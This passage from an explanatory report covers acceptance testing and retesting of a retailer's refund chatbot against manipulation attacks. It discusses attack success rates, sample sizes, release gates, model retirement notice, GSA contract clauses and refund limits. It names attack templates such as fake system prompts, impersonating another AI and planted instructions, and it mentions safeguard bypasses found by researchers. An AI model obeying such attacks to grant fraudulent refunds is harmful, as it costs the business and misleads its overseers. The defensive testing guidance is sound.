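which gives 7.84 × 0.0855 / 0.0009, or about 750. Detecting a rise from 3% to 4% would take about 5,300 per version. Sending the same attacks to both versions usually reduces these numbers.

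This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and that they represent the attacks the system will face. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. If the retailer writes 30 attacks and makes ten slightly reworded copies of each, the copies of a given attack may all succeed or all fail. In the worst case, 300 clean trials would count as only 30 independent ones, and the upper limit would be about 9.5% instead of 1%.

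Making the attacks representative is harder. The retailer can start with manipulative messages from its own support archive and add published attacks, rewritten to ask for refunds. But if the collection lacks an attack method, running more trials won't reveal whether the model is vulnerable to it.

### Contract terms and what providers offer

An acceptance test can look like a real attack to a provider's monitoring system, so the retailer should get written permission first. Otherwise, the provider may block its account during the test. The retailer also needs terms that keep the result useful afterwards: a fixed version, notice of changes and security incidents, and the model and filter versions in every response.

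Standard public terms offer much less. None of the contracts Facchini reviewed guarantees a stable model or a notice period, and all of them let the provider change or discontinue the service. Mistral promises "reasonable" notice before it discontinues a service but doesn't specify a number of days. Google's terms let it discontinue any API at any time without liability. Large customers may negotiate better terms.

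Providers make most promises about notice in their documentation, which they can edit whenever they like. Facchini compared the promised notice periods with what happened to particular models. Zava (2026) gives another example, the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*.

| Provider | Stated notice for generally available models | Notice given in one case |
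|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months, for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months, for mistral-large-2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | 61 days, for claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Not known, for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None | 3.5 months, for gemini-2.0-flash |

OpenAI and Mistral gave half the notice their documentation promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. Anthropic gave one day more notice than it promised. Google promised no notice but gave more than OpenAI or Mistral, so the stated period is a poor guide to the notice a buyer will get.

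Even six months' notice of a model's retirement does not warn a buyer about smaller changes. According to Facchini, OpenAI's documentation says that the company changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model. A fixed model name therefore only partly protects the retailer, which still needs a separate contract term covering changes to filters, default settings and routing.

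A small retailer has little chance of negotiating such terms with OpenAI or Google. It may do better with a smaller company that builds assistants on their models, but that company does not control when the developer retires a model. Zava advises buyers to ask for the developer's original notice along with the supplier's migration dates.

If the retailer hires an outside evaluator, it should also secure the right to be told if the test later turns out to be faulty. After the test-environment faults of 2026, a commentary in SC Media proposed two contract terms. The first would require the evaluator to tell every customer whose runs used a seriously defective environment, even if the defect was found in another customer's test. The second would let customers ask the evaluator to check their past runs against the faulty configuration. An evaluator can do this quickly only if it has kept good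 run records.

### When to retest

Once the assistant is in service, the retailer needs rules for when to test again. Conley and Chang propose release gates, conditions that hold back a new version until someone has reviewed it. One gate holds back a version if its single-turn ASR rises by more than 3 percentage points on any of the three most effective attack templates or the three weakest topics. In their study, the templates were impersonating another AI, soft paraphrase and fake system prompts, and the topics were hate speech, profanity and specialized advice. The retailer would replace most of these with refund fraud and planted instructions.

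The 3 pp threshold barely exceeds the margin of error for a comparison of two versions. Conley and Chang chose it to exceed the largest margin of error in their single-turn results, 2.11 pp for Amazon's Nova Lite, but that margin applies to one score based on 2,006 prompts. The difference between two such scores from separate samples has a margin √2 times as large, or 2.98 pp. Scores for a single template or topic are noisier because they use fewer prompts. With 200 prompts per version and an ASR of 27%, the margin for the difference is 8.7 pp, and chance alone would close the gate about a quarter of the time. Using the same prompts for both versions would reduce these false alarms.

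The same threshold is too loose for a strong model. A rise in the attack success rate from 1% to 3.9% would pass, although nearly four times as many attacks would succeed. The retailer could also require a larger test whenever the rate appears to double.

Another gate requires manual review when a model's single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates (ASRs) differ by more than 15 percentage points. This rule flags Gemini 3 Pro, whose single-turn score badly understated its weakness. But it also flags Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn ASR in the study, and it would miss a model with a 60% ASR on both tests. The rule is a useful reminder to check both scores, but the size of the gap does not show how vulnerable a model is.

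Facchini recommends a new audit after a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed fingerprint. On OpenAI's API, the fingerprint changes too often to be a practical trigger, so the retailer can instead watch the model name in each response and read the provider's changelog. It should also retest when it changes its own prompt or tools, or when a relevant new attack becomes public.

Some changes will come unannounced, so the retailer might also send the chatbot the same 100 attacks every week. A jump in ASR from 3% to 30% would be obvious immediately, but detecting a doubling to 6% would take almost eight weeks, because the retailer would need 750 results. Ordinary records can give an earlier warning. For example, a sudden fall in the share of blocked messages may mean a filter has changed, and an unexplained rise in refunds is worth investigating whatever the cause.

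### What public rules add

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, has turned several of these ideas into contract terms. Its new clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The clause applies when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and handles government data. GSA adopted it as a deviation from its existing regulations, and formal rulemaking will follow.

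Zava and The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describe these duties:

| Event | What the contractor must do |
|---|---|
| It adds or replaces a model | Give 30 days' written notice in advance |
| It discontinues or replaces a model | Make reasonable efforts to offer the successor alongside the old model, for at least 30 days for a major version or 15 for a minor one |
| It finds that a change has materially weakened the guardrails | Give notice within seven days, with the negative effects it found |
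| An outside provider retires the model | Pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor |
| An incident may affect government data | Report it within 72 hours, then daily until it is resolved |
| The government wants to run its own benchmarks | Make best efforts to provide tools for testing the production system |

The government can also suspend use of the model at any time, as FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports. The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, including a vendor's standard terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the override was a major concern for industry and that GSA kept it.

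These terms are stronger than the public ones in Facchini's review, but "reasonable efforts" does not guarantee access. The seven days also start only when the contractor identifies the problem, so a contractor that wrongly believes an update is harmless has nothing to report. This is a real possibility, since OpenAI's own tests missed the change in GPT-4o's behaviour in 2025.

Private buyers get none of these rights automatically. Zava recommends copying the structure into private contracts and testing each right during the pilot, for instance by running a benchmark on the production system. A demonstration on a separate endpoint would not show how the production system behaves.

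The EU's AI Act sets duties according to how risky a system's use is. For high-risk systems, Article 15 requires robustness and cybersecurity testing from December 2027, according to Conley and Chang. They point out that the rules don't specify whether the attacker gets one message or many, or how to break down the results.

Article 72 requires a company that offers a high-risk system to monitor it throughout its life, even when the underlying model belongs to someone else. But the original provider still controls that model, and Facchini finds no notice period in the Act for changes to it, so the company must monitor a system whose main component can change without warning. An assistant that handles furniture refunds is unlikely to count as high-risk, so these duties would probably not help the retailer.

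Some rules accept an audit for a fixed period. New York City, for example, accepts a bias audit of an automated hiring tool for up to a year. That is longer than any notice period in Facchini's comparison, so a vendor could withdraw the audited model before the audit expires.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. President Trump called its standards "morally binding", as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The companies later agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

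Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists among the controls monitoring in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and preventing models from gaining unintended access to other systems. An auditor could find that all the controls work properly and never test the retailer's prompt or refund tool.

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Unlike the White House accord, this requirement is legally binding, but it applies to developers and not to each customer's deployment.

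None of these measures makes an audit expire when the tested configuration changes. The GSA clause comes closest because it lets the government test the system as deployed and configured for its users, but it does not require such tests.

### The cost of retesting

A small buyer cannot repeat a full evaluation after every change. Comparing two versions with 750 attacks each produces 1,500 results. At two minutes each, a person would need 50 hours to read them, or 200 hours a year for four such comparisons. An automated grader saves most of this time, but someone still has to write the attacks and check a sample of the grades.

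Vendors can also shut down testing tools. Zava points out that OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard and API to shut down on 30 November 2026, the day Claude Sonnet 4.5 was due to retire. A company that used OpenAI's tool to compare Sonnet 4.5 with its successor would have had to rebuild its tests during the same 61 days. Buyers can reduce this risk by keeping their attacks and grading rules in files they control.

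Fixed versions reduce the number of retests but may delay security fixes. When researchers found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier in under three weeks. A contract that required 30 days' notice of every change would have delayed that fix. A better term would let the provider apply urgent security fixes immediately and report them soon afterwards, so the buyer can run a short test. The GSA clause has separate rules for emergency changes, according to The Legal 500. Buyers who run open-weight models face the same choice when deciding whether to update an inference engine, since keeping the old version keeps the test result valid but also keeps any security flaws.

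Buyers with similar systems can share the cost of testing. If 20 retailers use the same assistant from one supplier, they could pay for one thorough test of the common configuration and each run a smaller test of its own prompts. The more a retailer customizes its assistant, the less it can rely on the shared result. The retailers would also have to keep the attacks used in the shared test private so that developers could not train on them.

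Government testing is another way to share the work, but buyers can use the results to choose between models only if the models are named. In January 2026, Raconteur reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had made 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models and recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Every model was vulnerable, but the institute did not name them.

Facchini suggests auditing a provider's successive models as a class, because the main bias in Facchini's study persisted from one model to the next. This would work less well for security. In one study, the attack success rate tripled between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so the new version would have needed its own test even if the whole family had already been audited.

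Limiting what the model can access is often the cheapest option for a small buyer. Suppose the retailer's assistant faces 10,000 hostile conversations a year, each of which can obtain at most one refund. With an ASR of 1% and refunds of up to €50, the retailer could lose €5,000 a year. If an update doubled the ASR without anyone noticing, the possible loss would rise to €10,000. With a refund limit of €10, it would be €2,000 even after the doubling.

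The retailer can request a refund of €11 to check that the payment software enforces this limit. It has to repeat this test only when the payment software or its permissions change, not when the model changes. The drawback is that employees must handle every larger refund. The limit also doesn't prevent offensive answers or leaks of customer data, so the retailer should spend most of its testing budget on those.
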